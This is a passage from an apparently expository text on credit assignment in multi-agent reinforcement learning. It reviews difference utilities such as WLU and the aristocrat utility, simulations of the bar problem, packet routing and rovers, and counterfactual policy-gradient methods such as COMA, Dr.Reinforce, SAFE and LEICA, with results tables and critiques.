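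An agent that switches its sign always changes G from one extreme to the other, however many partners it has, so group size does not dilute its influence. The problem, as in the earlier task with G = x·y, is that the others' moves determine which choice is right. If s is equally likely to be +1 or −1, there is no signal to recover.

To see what AU removes in general, assume that the agents choose independently and split G into four parts:

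G(z) = m + a(z_i) + b(z_-i) + c(z_i, z_-i).

Here m is the overall average of G, a is the average effect of the agent's own move, and b is the average effect of the others' moves. The remainder, c, is the interaction, meaning the part of G in which the effect of the agent's move depends on what the others do. Averaging G over the agent's own moves gives m + b, the part that does not depend on the agent's move. AU subtracts only this part from G, which leaves a + c.

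The table compares three tasks in which agent i has 100 partners and everyone chooses between two options with equal probability. Noise is the square root of the average variance caused by the others' choices, where the average is over agent i's two options.

| World utility | AU | Noise in G | Noise in AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the picks | z_i − 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Closeness of the sum to 50, −(z_i + S − 50)² | S − 49.5 for picking 0, 49.5 − S for picking 1 | about 36 | 5 |
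| Product of the signs | z_i · s | 1 | 1 |

In the middle task, most of the noise in G comes from how far the group is from its target, and AU removes that. What remains depends on whether the others' total is too high or too low, which also determines the agent's better pick.

Wolpert proposes another factored utility, the collapsed utility, for tasks in which the agent's moves can lead to only two values of G, given the others' moves. It equals 1 for the higher value and 0 for the lower, so it involves no move probabilities and has no self-consistency problem. In the product task, though, it only changes −1 and +1 to 0 and 1, so the agent would still need to know s before choosing, or the others would have to stop changing their signs.

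## Simulations that compared private utilities

In 1999 Wolpert and Tumer ran the bar problem with each of its three rewards: an equal share of the night's value, the whole of G (the team reward), and G minus the value G would have without the agent (WLU). Every run had 168 agents and c = 6, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The agents used Boltzmann exploration with a decreasing temperature. The table shows how long G took to reach its maximum. The WLU times follow from Wolpert and Tumer's finding that the team reward took five times as long as WLU with one valued night and more than thirty times as long with seven equal nights.

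| Version of the problem | WLU | Team reward | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one night counts | about 250 weeks | 1,250 weeks | G fell as the agents learned |
| All seven nights count equally | under 220 weeks | 6,500 weeks | G fell as the agents learned |

Equal shares perform worst when only one night has value. If x guests come that night, each receives 7 · exp(−x/6), while every other night gives them nothing, so an agent is always better off attending the valued night, however crowded it is. The week is worth the most, 15.5, when 6 guests attend that night, and practically nothing when all 168 do.

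When all nights counted equally, agents with WLU reached the best attendance pattern by week 2,000, with 6 agents on each of six nights and 132 on the remaining night. The 132 agents stay on their worthless night because each receives a reward of about 0 there, but would receive −0.027 as the seventh agent on one of the other nights.

The team reward led to the best week too, but much later. Wolpert and Tumer also varied the number of agents in the version with one valued night and compared the results at week 2,000. The team reward did well in small groups but worse as the group grew. WLU's performance fell much less with group size, and equal shares did badly at every size.

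The factor of thirty is harder to interpret. In the week with 24 guests every night, WLU is about 20 times as learnable as the team reward. The number of rounds an agent needs grows with the square of that ratio, which would suggest a factor of 400. Even an agent with a perfectly clear reward has to try every night and wait for the temperature to fall, which probably narrows the gap. The comparison may also have been unfair to the team reward, because Wolpert and Tumer used the same learning rate and temperatures for all three rewards, and their next experiments showed that the team reward works best at a much higher temperature.

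### Which move to clamp

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, compared private utilities based on three clamped moves, "absent", "present every night" and "average", with the team reward. They used 60 agents, set c to 3 and kept the temperature constant. The agents first chose nights at random to collect data, then began to learn, giving recent rewards more weight than old ones. In this version, the best week is worth 6.6, and a week with the agents spread evenly over the seven nights is worth 3.4.

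Over 500 weeks and 100 runs, agents with the average clamp quickly reached the best week. Agents with the "absent" clamp quickly reached a good but lower level. Agents with the "present every night" clamp or the team reward did poorly. Wolpert and Tumer did not run the aristocrat utility in its exact form, and the average clamp stands in for it here.

Theorem 3 correctly predicts the order in which the utilities performed, but not the size of the differences between them. For 60 agents spread evenly over the week, it makes the average clamp 19 times as learnable as the team reward, the "absent" clamp 18 times and the "present every night" clamp 7 times. These ratios don't explain why the average clamp clearly outperformed "absent", or why a sevenfold gain in learnability improved performance so little. The calculation applies only to a single week's attendance pattern, which changes as the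 agents learn.

In the same comparison with more agents, up to about 300, performance again fell most under the team reward as the group grew. It fell less under all three versions of WLU, by an amount that depended on the clamp.

Wolpert and Tumer then had each agent attend several nights a week. Agents still chose from seven actions, such as "nights 1 to 3" or "nights 2 to 4", so the learning task stayed about equally hard. When agents attended three nights, the "present every night" clamp did almost as well as the "absent" clamp. When they attended six, "present every night" matched the average clamp, which performed well throughout. A clamp tended to do better the closer it was to the agents' average behaviour. An agent that attends six nights out of seven has an average attendance of 6/7 on any night, which is close to the 1 of "present every night", while an agent that attends one night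 averages 1/7, which is close to the 0 of "absent".

In a shorter write-up by Wolpert and Tumer, with 20 runs per setting, the temperatures that worked best were between 0.01 and 0.02 for the three versions of WLU and between 0.1 and 0.2 for the team reward. This difference strongly affects agents' choices in the version with one night a week. In the best week, an agent that switches from a good night to the crowded one lowers G by 0.077. If its estimates are accurate, it is about 47 times as likely to pick the good night as the crowded one at a temperature of 0.02, but only about twice as likely at 0.1.

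Agents with the team reward can't use the lower temperature, because their estimates are so noisy that they would commit to whichever night happened to look best. They need the extra randomness to keep correcting their mistakes, but it also stops them from acting on small real differences. Even at its best temperature, the team reward did worse than WLU with either the average or the "absent" clamp for any number of nights, so tuning alone doesn't explain the 1999 result.

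The average clamp was also the least sensitive to temperature. Its results stayed good until the temperature was so high that the agents acted almost at random. "Absent" had a narrower range of good temperatures, and the other two rewards had an even narrower range and lower peak performance.

### Packet routing and Braess's paradox

The routing experiments compared WLU with a selfish goal. Wolpert and Tumer simulated networks of five to eighteen routers. For each destination, a router with more than one outgoing link chose where to send the traffic. The cost of passing through a router depended on its average load over a recent period, and the world utility was the total cost.

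The selfish routers used an idealised shortest-path algorithm. They had data on the recent load on every router in the network and sent their packets along the path that was best for those packets. Real routers use outdated estimates, so the idealised version should do at least as well as any real one.

The routers with WLU had less information and learned from experience. They began with records from when the shortest-path algorithm ran the network, with each decision scored by WLU. For each possible link, a router predicted the loads that would result from choosing it, found the most similar loads in its records and used the WLU value stored with them as its estimate. It then chose the link with the best estimate.

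Wolpert and Tumer ran each network with and without additional links. The table shows the average cost per packet in five of their cases. Hex is the road network from the earlier example of Braess's paradox.

| Network and load | Shortest path, original links | Shortest path, links added | WLU, original links | WLU, links added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootes, loads 2 and 1 | 8.07 | 10.40 | 8.07 | 7.88 |
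| Bootes with other costs, loads 4 and 2 | 41.07 | 50.47 | 41.07 | 44.13 |
| Hex, load 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |
| Butterfly, loads 3, 2 and 1 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Ray, loads 4 and 4 | 165.4 | 197.7 | 166.0 | 165.6 |

Across the 26 combinations of network, cost function and load, the added links raised costs in 18 cases with shortest-path routing and in 5 with WLU. The largest increase was 31% for shortest-path routing and 7% for WLU. Wolpert and Tumer's headline result is that shortest-path routing cost up to 32% more than WLU, a figure that comes from the first row of the table (10.40 against 7.88). Without the added links, the two methods usually cost about the same.

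However, a second algorithm chose the link in half of the WLU routers' decisions, on average. This algorithm had access to the loads on all routers and calculated WLU directly instead of looking it up. Wolpert and Tumer call this "steering" and use it to imitate a better learner, since theirs was crude and never explored on its own. The steered decisions also gave the learner more varied records.

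Other runs used less steering. The routers needed very little of it on Butterfly and Bootes. Unsteered routers only matched the shortest-path algorithm on Hex, and they did worse than it on Ray, where many routers have a choice of links. Even a little steering put them ahead on Ray. The results in the table are therefore good evidence that WLU is a better goal for a router than its own packets' costs, but weaker evidence that a simple learner can achieve that goal with local information.

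They also provide little evidence about learnability. With full knowledge of the loads, a router that minimises WLU makes the same choices as one that minimises the total cost of the current traffic, because WLU and total cost differ only by a term the router can't affect, so a team reward would have done just as well. The selfish routers did worse because their goal was misaligned, even though they could calculate it perfectly.

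Even the fully informed algorithm was not optimal, since its WLU left out the effect of current traffic on later costs. Wolpert and Tumer show with a small example that this omission can raise the average cost. A router sends one packet at a time over link A or link B. The cost on A is the square of A's share of the last 1,000 packets, and the cost on B is B's share. A router that always takes the currently cheaper link sends 62% of its packets over A, at an average cost of at least 0.380. If it sent 55% over A, the average cost would be at most 0.371. The first router does worse because its rule doesn't account for how each packet raises the link's cost for later packets.

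### Collecting tokens in a grid

The bar agents receive a reward after every decision, but a rover may have to cross ground that earns it nothing to reach something valuable. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert studied this problem in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, using the grid task in which rovers collect tokens. Rovers move one square at a time, and the first to enter a square takes its token, worth between 0 and 1. The tokens return at the end of the episode. The world utility is the total value of the tokens collected.

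A small example has two agents, two time steps and two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Agent 1 can reach the 10 on its second step by moving right twice. Agent 2 can take the 10 on its first step by moving left, or the 5 on its second step by moving right twice. If agent 2's private utility counts only the tokens it picks up, it takes the 10. Agent 1 then arrives too late, nobody collects the 5, and G is 10 instead of 15.

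WLU corrects this over the episode. The calculation keeps agent 1's path fixed but recomputes which tokens agent 1 collects along it. Agent 2 receives 10 on the first step, because nobody else would have collected anything by then, and −10 on the second, because without it agent 1 would have picked up that token. The sum is 0, which is agent 2's real contribution. If agent 2 goes for the other token instead, its WLU is 5.

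In the main experiments, 10 agents moved on a 10 × 10 grid for 10 steps per episode, or 100 agents on a 32 × 32 grid for 32 steps. They learned by Q-learning with one of four rewards:

- **Selfish.** Each agent received the value of the tokens it picked up itself. With 10 agents, the group ended up doing worse than if everyone had moved at random, because all of them went after the most valuable tokens.
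- **Team reward.** The agents did worse at first, then slowly improved. With 100 agents they had a harder time, because each agent's share in the result was smaller.
- **WLU with the agent removed.** With 10 agents, the result was almost optimal. This reward also kept its advantage as the group grew.
- **An approximate aristocrat utility.** This did about as well as WLU, but not better.

The selfish agents did acceptably when there were very few of them, since they seldom pursued the same token. Their results worsened rapidly as the number of agents grew, because conflicts became more common. Agents with the team reward also did worse in larger groups, but because additional agents made their learning signal noisier.

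The fourth result is a little disappointing, because the aristocrat utility should be at least as learnable as WLU. The exact utility requires an average over all of an agent's possible sequences of moves, and an agent with four directions and ten steps has 4^10 of them, more than a million. Tumer and colleagues instead averaged over only the four directions in the latest step and treated them as equally likely. They call this version "handicapped", and its failure to beat WLU isn't evidence against the exact utility.

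### Comparing rewards before training

Agogino and Tumer's work on noisy rovers suggests a way to compare rewards that takes less computation than training a team with each one. They measured factoredness from random behaviour, and a designer can use the same behaviour to estimate learnability, plot the two measures against each other and pick a reward that scores high on both.

For the bar problem, the plot would have only three points. The points below are for 168 agents with 24 guests every night, and are listed with the outcome of training in the version with seven equal nights.

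| Reward | Degree of factoredness | Learnability | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 0 | 0.21 | G fell |
| Team reward | 1 | 0.012 | Best week after 6,500 weeks |
| WLU, clamped to "absent" | 1 | 0.25 | Best week in under 220 weeks |

The first two columns of numbers are enough to identify the best private utility, and they show how the other two fail. Agents get a clear signal from an equal share, but it leads them in the wrong direction. The team reward gives them only a weak signal, though it does point in the right direction.

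The method's results depend on which states the agents visit. In the best possible week, the equal share is fully factored on the good nights, so a designer who sampled only agents on those nights would reach the opposite conclusion. Sampling random behaviour can also mislead, because rovers that move at random may rarely crowd around the same point of interest. Trained rovers often will, and a selfish reward does the most harm when they do.

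### Packing bins and choosing music formats

Wolpert and colleagues used WLU for search problems that don't naturally involve agents. In the bin-packing test with 20 items, WLU did clearly better on average than simulated annealing and the team reward. With WLU, 64% of the runs came within one bin of the best result, or 72% when annealing was added, while no run with annealing alone or the team reward came that close. But WLU plus annealing was less predictable than annealing alone, and its worst run used 8 bins, one more than the worst run with annealing alone.

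Moving one item usually leaves the number of bins unchanged, so that number gives an agent almost nothing to learn from. Clamping cannot solve this problem, because an agent's move changes its difference utility only if the move changes G. Wolpert and colleagues therefore gave every algorithm a smoother score that favours full and empty bins over half-full ones, and counted bins only to measure the result.

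Their largest claim is an estimate that annealing would need over 200,000 steps, more than 1,000 times as many, to reach the level that WLU with annealing reached in 200. They ran annealing for only 15,000 steps and extrapolated the rest with a straight line. They call this optimistic for annealing, since its progress would normally slow down.

In their second problem, 100 people arranged in a ring each choose three out of four formats for their home music systems. A person is happier with a format if they like it, if their friends use it, and if many people use it, which makes its music cheaper. G is everyone's total happiness. Wolpert and colleagues compared clamping a person's choice to no formats with clamping it to all four. The first clamp corresponds to the Groves mechanism. They reported that the second did better by more than two orders of magnitude.

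This matches the pattern in the bar problem. On average, a person who picks three formats out of four uses each format three quarters of the time, which is closer to "all" than to "none". Both clamps give factored utilities, so the economists' version had the right incentives and performed worse only because its reward was harder to learn from. On this reading, the comparison is better evidence that learnability matters than the routing experiments are.

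### What the simulations made easy

In all these tasks, the designer had an exact formula for G and could evaluate it for a joint move that never happened. In the bar problem, this takes one subtraction. In the routing networks, each router would calculate its own part of WLU and pass it to the others, much as routers already exchange path updates. A team of real rovers would need to determine what the others would have found if one rover had been absent, which no sensor can measure.

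Wolpert and Lawson dealt with part of this problem in their simulations with 50 agents. Clamping an agent's first move directly requires running the whole chain of later changes again without it, once for every agent. They avoided these reruns when the system was linear, meaning that the effects of the first moves add up. Suppose that raising one agent's move by 1 changes three parts of the final state by 2, 0 and −1, and the agent chose 3. Its total effect is then 6, 0 and −3. If the final state is (10, 4, 5), it would have been (4, 4, 8) without the agent. The designer can calculate this from a single run, but has to know how strongly each agent affects each part of the final state. For nonlinear systems, Wolpert and Lawson had to use more complicated calculations and approximations.

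The learners were simple as well, mostly tables of averages with one entry per action. Wolpert and Tumer chose them so that differences in the results would come from the rewards. The comparisons are therefore easy to interpret, but they don't show how much a better learner would narrow the gap. A learner that could predict the other agents' moves, for example, would have less noise to deal with under the team reward.

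Nearly all of this evidence also comes from the people who developed the theory. Parkes's simulations are an exception, but they used groups of at most eight members, so they can't confirm the results for large collectives, where the theory predicts the greatest gains.

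## Learning the counterfactual: reward models and the COMA algorithm

Computing a difference utility requires the value of G for a joint move that never happened, and most tasks have no formula for that value. When five soldiers win a skirmish in a computer game, the game shows the team's score, but not what the score would have been if the third soldier had retreated.

One remedy is to reset the simulation to the same state, change one agent's action, keep everything else the same and read off the new score. The wonderful life utility (WLU) needs one extra run per agent at every time step. The aristocrat utility (AU), which compares an agent's action with its average action, needs one for each action the agent didn't take, so eight agents with five actions each need 32 extra runs per time step. Many simple test tasks allow such resets, but a complex game may not, and they are impossible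 in the real world.

The other two remedies learn the missing value from experience. A reward model is a neural network that predicts the team's immediate reward for any state and joint action. A critic is a network that predicts the total reward from that moment on. Either can make predictions for an action that no agent took. Agents need these networks only while they learn. Training usually happens in a simulator, where a central program has access to everything, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. Researchers call this centralized training for decentralized execution.

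### How a baseline reduces noise

The best-known methods of both kinds learn by policy gradient. An agent's policy gives each action a the probability π(a), which depends on adjustable parameters θ. In REINFORCE, the simplest such method, the agent takes an action, observes the total reward R that follows, and updates

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇log π(a).

The gradient ∇log π(a) is the direction that makes action a more likely. If all rewards are positive, every action the agent tries is reinforced, including the bad ones. The agent comes to favour good actions only because their updates are larger, and this can take many trials to show.

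Designers therefore subtract a baseline b from R. The agent in the AU example plays A three quarters of the time and B otherwise. A leads to G = 10 and B to G = 14. Suppose a single parameter θ controls the choice, with π(B) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Then ∇log π is ¾ after B and −¼ after A. With α = 1, the table shows how far θ moves without a baseline and with a baseline of 11, the agent's average G. A positive step makes B more likely.

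| Learning signal | Step after A | Step after B | Average step | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | −2.5 | +10.5 | 0.75 | 31.7 |
| G − 11 | +0.25 | +2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The average step is the same in both rows, but the variance is 42 times smaller with the baseline. Without the baseline, the agent moves the wrong way every time it plays A.

The average step stays the same because the baseline contributes nothing to it:

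Σ_a π(a) · b · ∇log π(a) = b · Σ_a ∇π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The first equality holds because π(a) · ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a), and the second because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline may depend on the state and the other agents' actions, but not on the agent's own action. The subtracted term of a difference utility must meet the same condition.

### A learned model of the reward

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) combines REINFORCE with AU in a method called Dr.Reinforce. At each time step, the method takes the team's reward and subtracts the average reward over the agent's possible actions, weighted by the agent's current policy, with the other agents' actions fixed. The discounted sum of these differences from that step onwards replaces R in the update.

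Dr.Reinforce requires a known reward function. A second version, Dr.ReinforceR, is for cases where the designer doesn't have one, and it trains a network to predict the team's reward from the state and the joint action. Only the subtracted average comes from this network. The first term is still the reward the team actually received. In a single-step task, an inaccurate network therefore adds noise but can't change which action the agent learns to prefer.

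This guarantee can fail in longer tasks. Castellini and colleagues prove that their subtracted terms leave the expected update unchanged, but they assume that the agent's current action can't affect the terms from later steps. Suppose an agent can open a door on the first step, which lets its teammates collect a reward of 10 on the second. On the first step, the reward is 0 for either action, so the difference is 0. On the second step, once the door is open, the reward is 10 whatever the agent does, so the difference is again 0. The agent gets no credit for opening the door, although the team gains 10. The subtracted term still contains consequences of the agent's earlier move, which is the problem that Wolpert and Tumer's effect sets address.

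### COMA step by step

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid this problem by taking the difference between predicted totals instead of immediate rewards. Their algorithm, COMA, trains one central critic Q(s, u), which estimates the discounted total reward to expect if the agents take joint action u in state s and then follow their current policies. Each round of training works as follows:

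1. The agents play some episodes. Each chooses its actions from its own history of observations and actions.
2. The critic learns from these episodes. Its target for each step combines the rewards that actually followed over the next few steps with its own estimate of what comes after them.
3. For each agent i and each step, the critic receives the other agents' actions u_-i as input and returns one value for every action that agent i could have taken.
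4. The average of these values, weighted by the agent's current policy π_i, is the counterfactual baseline.
5. The agent's advantage is the value of the joint action the team actually took, minus this baseline:

A_i(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ_a π_i(a) · Q(s, (a, u_-i)).

6. The agent updates its policy by policy gradient, with A_i in place of R.

The third step keeps the network small. With five agents and ten actions each, a critic with one output for each joint action would need 100,000 outputs, whereas COMA's critic needs ten. It calculates the baseline in one pass without extra simulation, and the designer doesn't have to choose a default action.

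The advantage has the same form as AU, with Q in place of G. In the door example, an accurate critic predicts 10 if the agent opens the door and 0 if it doesn't, so the agent gets credit on the step where its action made the difference.

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, objects to basing COMA's critic on the state s alone. The agents act on their histories, so two teams in the same state but with different histories may behave differently from then on. The state and the joint action therefore don't determine the expected total reward. Amato calls such a critic incorrect and writes COMA's advantage with the agents' joint history instead of the state.

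### Why the changing average does no harm

AU is hard for Q-learners to use because its subtracted term changes as the agent learns, which leaves outdated entries in the agent's table. COMA avoids this problem because it never stores an advantage. Its critic learns Q, which doesn't contain the baseline, and COMA recomputes the baseline from the current policy whenever it needs one. Changes in the baseline between updates don't bias the update, because the baseline contributes zero to the expected update under any policy.

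The update must treat the baseline as a fixed number, for the same reason that AU's subtracted term must stay fixed while an agent compares its actions. COMA's expected gradient is then the same as the team reward's. Foerster and colleagues use this to prove that COMA converges to a local optimum, given a suitable critic that learns fast enough to keep up with the policies.

### The StarCraft experiments

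Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in StarCraft, a war game in which a moment can't be replayed with one action changed. Each agent controlled one unit and could see only as far as its weapon could fire. The game's built-in program controlled an enemy team of the same size and type. All agents received the same reward, which was the damage they inflicted minus half the damage they took, plus 10 for each kill. For a win, they received another 200 plus the team's remaining health.

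The restricted view made the task much harder. A hand-written rule that makes the units advance and attack one enemy at a time won 98% of battles between teams of five marines when the units had a full view, but only 66% when their view was restricted.

The comparison methods leave out parts of COMA. In the independent version, each agent has a critic that uses only that agent's observations. "Central V" has a central critic that estimates the value of the state but not of particular actions. "Central Q and V" learns both values centrally and uses V as the baseline, so every agent subtracts the same number. The table shows the percentage of battles won at the end of training, averaged over 35 runs per method. For independent critics, it lists the better of two versions.

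| Teams | Hand-written rule | Independent critics | Central V | Central Q and V | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

COMA scored highest of the learning methods in all four scenarios, though the hand-written rule scored higher in the last one. Comparing the last two columns comes closest to isolating the effect of the counterfactual baseline, which added between 4 and 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals for these two methods overlap in every scenario except the battle of the wraiths. In three of the four scenarios, moving from independent critics to "central Q and V" improved results more than moving from there to COMA.

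Even in this comparison, some of COMA's lead may come from errors cancelling out rather than from better credit assignment. "Central Q and V" subtracts one learned estimate from another, and the two can be wrong in different ways. COMA takes both terms from the same network, so an error that raises all of an agent's action values equally cancels out.

Foerster and colleagues also compared COMA's best runs with published central controllers that saw the whole battlefield and could use more powerful commands. COMA won 95% of battles with five marines, against 99% and 100% for two such controllers. With dragoons and zealots it won 65%, against 61% and 90%. COMA's agents achieved these results with restricted views, but its average across runs was much lower.

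### What a better baseline cannot change

COMA's baseline adds zero to the expected update, so it doesn't change the agents' objective. The team reward is already factored, so COMA improves only learnability. In the climbing game, two agents tend to settle for a payoff of 7 because a failed attempt at 11 brings a penalty of 30. COMA with a perfect critic follows the same expected gradient as the team reward, so it tends to get stuck in the same way, though its updates are less noisy.

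*Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that COMA evaluates an agent's action against whatever its teammates happened to do at that moment, so their exploration still adds variance to the agent's gradient. AU leaves the same kind of noise in the earlier task where 101 agents try to bring the sum of their picks to 50. This noise disappears only if the effect of an agent's action doesn't depend on its teammates. The paper proposes averaging an agent's advantage over its teammates' possible actions, using a separate local critic for each agent.

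COMA also depends on the accuracy of its critic. Suppose the true values of two actions are 10 and 14, but the critic estimates 12 and 11. COMA then makes the worse action more likely, and no choice of baseline can prevent this, because the error is in the action values themselves. The agent's learning signal is neither factored nor informative about the real task. Dr.ReinforceR is less exposed to this kind of error because its first term is a real reward.

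The critic is hard to train because its targets contain its own estimates and the correct values change whenever the policies change. A reward model is easier to train because the reward for a given state and joint action stays the same. Both networks have to be accurate for actions that agents rarely take, since the counterfactual average includes them.

Castellini and colleagues tested how much this matters with teams of three to eight agents on a 10 × 10 grid. In one task, rovers had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. In the other, predators earned a team reward for keeping a randomly moving prey in sight. The reward model and the critics had the same network structure, and each result is an average over ten runs.

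With three rovers, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies. In larger teams both fell short, but Dr.ReinforceR stayed ahead of COMA. Dr.Reinforce with the exact reward function always did well. In the predator task, Dr.ReinforceR came close to the exact version at every team size. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than agents that learned separately from the team reward without a critic. Evidently the flaw in the multi-step proof did little harm in these two tasks.

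Castellini and colleagues then compared the networks' predictions with the true values. The critic's errors were generally larger than the reward model's, especially in the rover task, where the critic overestimated most values. With many predators, the critic's errors became very small, but the policies were still poor. The critic had accurately learned the value of bad behaviour, and its estimates did little to help the agents improve.

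The reward model's predictions for randomly chosen states and actions became much worse with more rovers, which probably explains why Dr.ReinforceR fell behind the exact version in larger teams. All methods also used learning rates tuned for three agents, so some of the decline as teams grew may come from poor tuning.

### Why COMA did poorly in later benchmarks

In 2019, a group that included four of COMA's five developers released the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a standard set of battles, and COMA did badly on it. *Semi-On-Policy Training for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Vasilev, Peng and colleagues, 2021) cites one comparison in which COMA fell far behind even simple methods that learn action values. It also cites *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020), which compared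 nine algorithms on 25 tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm for each group of tasks and gave COMA and similar methods ten times as much experience as the others (40 million steps instead of 4 million on SMAC). COMA still performed poorly, even in simple battles.

Vasilev and colleagues looked for the cause in COMA's implementation and found three problems:

- **The critic contradicts itself.** Besides the state, it receives the observation and identity number of the agent it is evaluating. It can therefore give two agents different values for the same joint action, and one may try to make that joint action more likely while the other tries to make it less likely.
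- **The critic learns from too little at once.** With eight episodes in a batch, the original program updates the critic after every eight steps of data, which makes learning unstable.
- **COMA throws its data away.** The update assumes that the data come from the current policies, so the program discards each batch after using it once.

They gave the critic the same inputs for every agent, trained it on whole batches, and reused recent episodes for several updates, assuming the policies had changed little in the meantime. Across all 14 battles, the average win rate was more than three times that of the original COMA. Most of the gain came from combining whole batches with reused episodes, and correcting the contradictory critic added less than they had expected.

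The same study gives a reason to doubt that credit assignment was what limited performance. With the same reuse of data, "central V", which has no counterfactual baseline, beat the repaired COMA in most battles. Vasilev and colleagues suggest that credit assignment may hardly matter on SMAC. But, as they note, the two methods also differ in what the critic has to learn. Central V estimates a value for each state, while COMA estimates one for each combination of state and joint action, and there are vastly more of these combinations. COMA's baseline may therefore have helped, but not enough to make up for a critic that is harder to learn. The SMAC battles that Papoudakis and colleagues used also involve only two to ten agents, so the team reward is diluted much less than in the collectives of hundreds that Wolpert and Tumer studied.

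Amato describes COMA as very influential but no longer widely used, since newer methods tend to do better. One of these, MAPPO, limits how far a policy can move in one update and gives all agents the same advantage, with no counterfactual term.

But success on SMAC doesn't always carry over to other tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven algorithms, including COMA, on tasks such as cooking, foraging and moving shelves in a warehouse. Many algorithms that had been among the best on SMAC did worse than standard methods on these tasks. Agents in StarCraft have to survive enemy attacks, whereas agents in these tasks often have to explore together for a long time and then act at the same moment.

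### Training for learnability directly

The 2022 method by Kim and colleagues avoids COMA's critic over joint actions and uses learnability as a training target. It relies on successor features. One network turns an agent's observations into a list of features whose weighted sum predicts the reward. A second network predicts each feature's discounted future total, and the weighted sum of these totals is the value of the situation.

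This makes the value easy to divide. Suppose two features have weights 2 and 3 and expected future totals of 4 and 5. The value is then 2 · 4 + 3 · 5 = 23. If the first feature describes an enemy within the agent's range and the second a fight on the other side of the map, then 8 belongs to the agent and 15 to its teammates. For each feature, the method learns a number β between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the feature counts as the agent's own. To get the agent's private utility, the method subtracts the teammates' part from a central critic's estimate of the team's value.

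Kim and colleagues estimate learnability as the typical change in the agent's part of the value from one step to the next, divided by the typical change in the teammates' part. They adjust β during training to raise this ratio.

They tested the method on three kinds of task:

- In a chase with three predators, it found a good solution but learned more slowly than some simpler methods. COMA struggled.
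- In five StarCraft battles, it matched the other methods in the two easy ones. In the two with the most varied or most numerous units, one of which had 27 marines fighting 30, it was the only method that learned to win.
- In a game of capture the flag with five or seven agents per side, it clearly beat independent learners and QMIX, a method that builds the team's value from separate values for each agent.

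When Kim and colleagues removed β, training became less stable, which suggests that dividing the value helped. During training, estimated learnability rose and factoredness fell slightly. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to their approximation of AU. One likely reason is that the method computes the teammates' part from the agent's own observations, which the agent's actions influence, so the subtracted term no longer depends only on the teammates.

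The rise in learnability is weaker evidence than it appears, because β determines both the private utility and the estimate of its learnability. If β were 1 for every feature, the teammates' part would be zero and the estimated learnability would be infinite, even though the agent's private utility would be the whole team value, the noisy signal the method is meant to replace.

### Default actions from past play

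COMA's baseline averages over a list of possible actions, but no such list exists when an agent can choose any steering angle. In *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (July 2026), Huang proposed returning to a single default action, but drawing it at random from the agent's past actions. The baseline is the critic's value for the joint action with the agent's real action replaced by this default.

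This is WLU with a randomly chosen clamp for any one draw, and averaging over many draws gives AU with weights taken from past behaviour. The default changes as the agent learns. In one of Huang's driving tasks, two cars mostly drew steering angles near zero early in training. After 100,000 episodes they mostly drew angles to the left, because they had learned to pass oncoming traffic on that side.

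In these tasks, a group of cars starts close together and has to avoid oncoming vehicles and one another. The table shows the trained cars' collision rates. Huang, who calls the method SAFE, ran each experiment three times.

| Cars in the team, oncoming vehicles | SAFE | COMA | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0.029 | 0.859 | 0.048 | 0.770 |
| 3, 2 | 0.067 | 0.993 | 0.759 | 0.998 |
| 5, 2 | 0.082 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
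| 7, 2 | 0.091 | 0.423 | 0.500 | 0.293 |

The comparison with COMA and QMIX isn't a fair test of credit assignment, because both could choose only among five coarse commands, such as "left lane" or "slower", in a task where a small steering error causes a crash. Their lower collision rates in the seven-car scenario don't indicate better driving either, since Huang reports that none of the methods compared with SAFE converged to a good policy there.

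A second experiment, with three cars, is more informative because the cars could steer freely in every version. SAFE did better than versions whose default action was fixed at driving straight ahead or set to the average of 32 past actions. It also did better than versions with a sampled form of COMA's baseline or no baseline.

The theory doesn't explain this result. Huang proves that the baseline adds no bias, but the proof covers any baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's current action, including the versions that did worse. Huang also found that using one sampled action worked better than averaging the critic's values for 30 to 100 of them, although averaging ought to reduce noise. The result is even harder to explain for the deterministic policy gradient, the type of update for which Huang designed the method. This update adjusts an agent's action in the direction in which the critic's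 value rises. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action has no effect on this update, so it can't reduce noise. Each experiment had only three runs, so the advantage needs to be repeated elsewhere before designers rely on it.

### Rewarding actions for what they change later

Teams often fail when their opponents change tactics. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon et al., 2026) presents a method for this problem, LEICA, which applies the counterfactual comparison to changes in the state instead of changes in reward.

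The method first divides the state into a part that the team's actions change immediately, such as the positions of its own units, and a part that changes mainly through the opponents or the environment. To find this division, the method trains a network to predict the next state and checks which parts of the prediction change when it replaces one agent's action. This resembles the search for an agent's effect set. The method finds the division during the first tenth of training and then keeps it fixed.

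Two more networks then learn how each agent's action changes the first part and how the second part responds one step later. With their help, the program calculates an extra reward:

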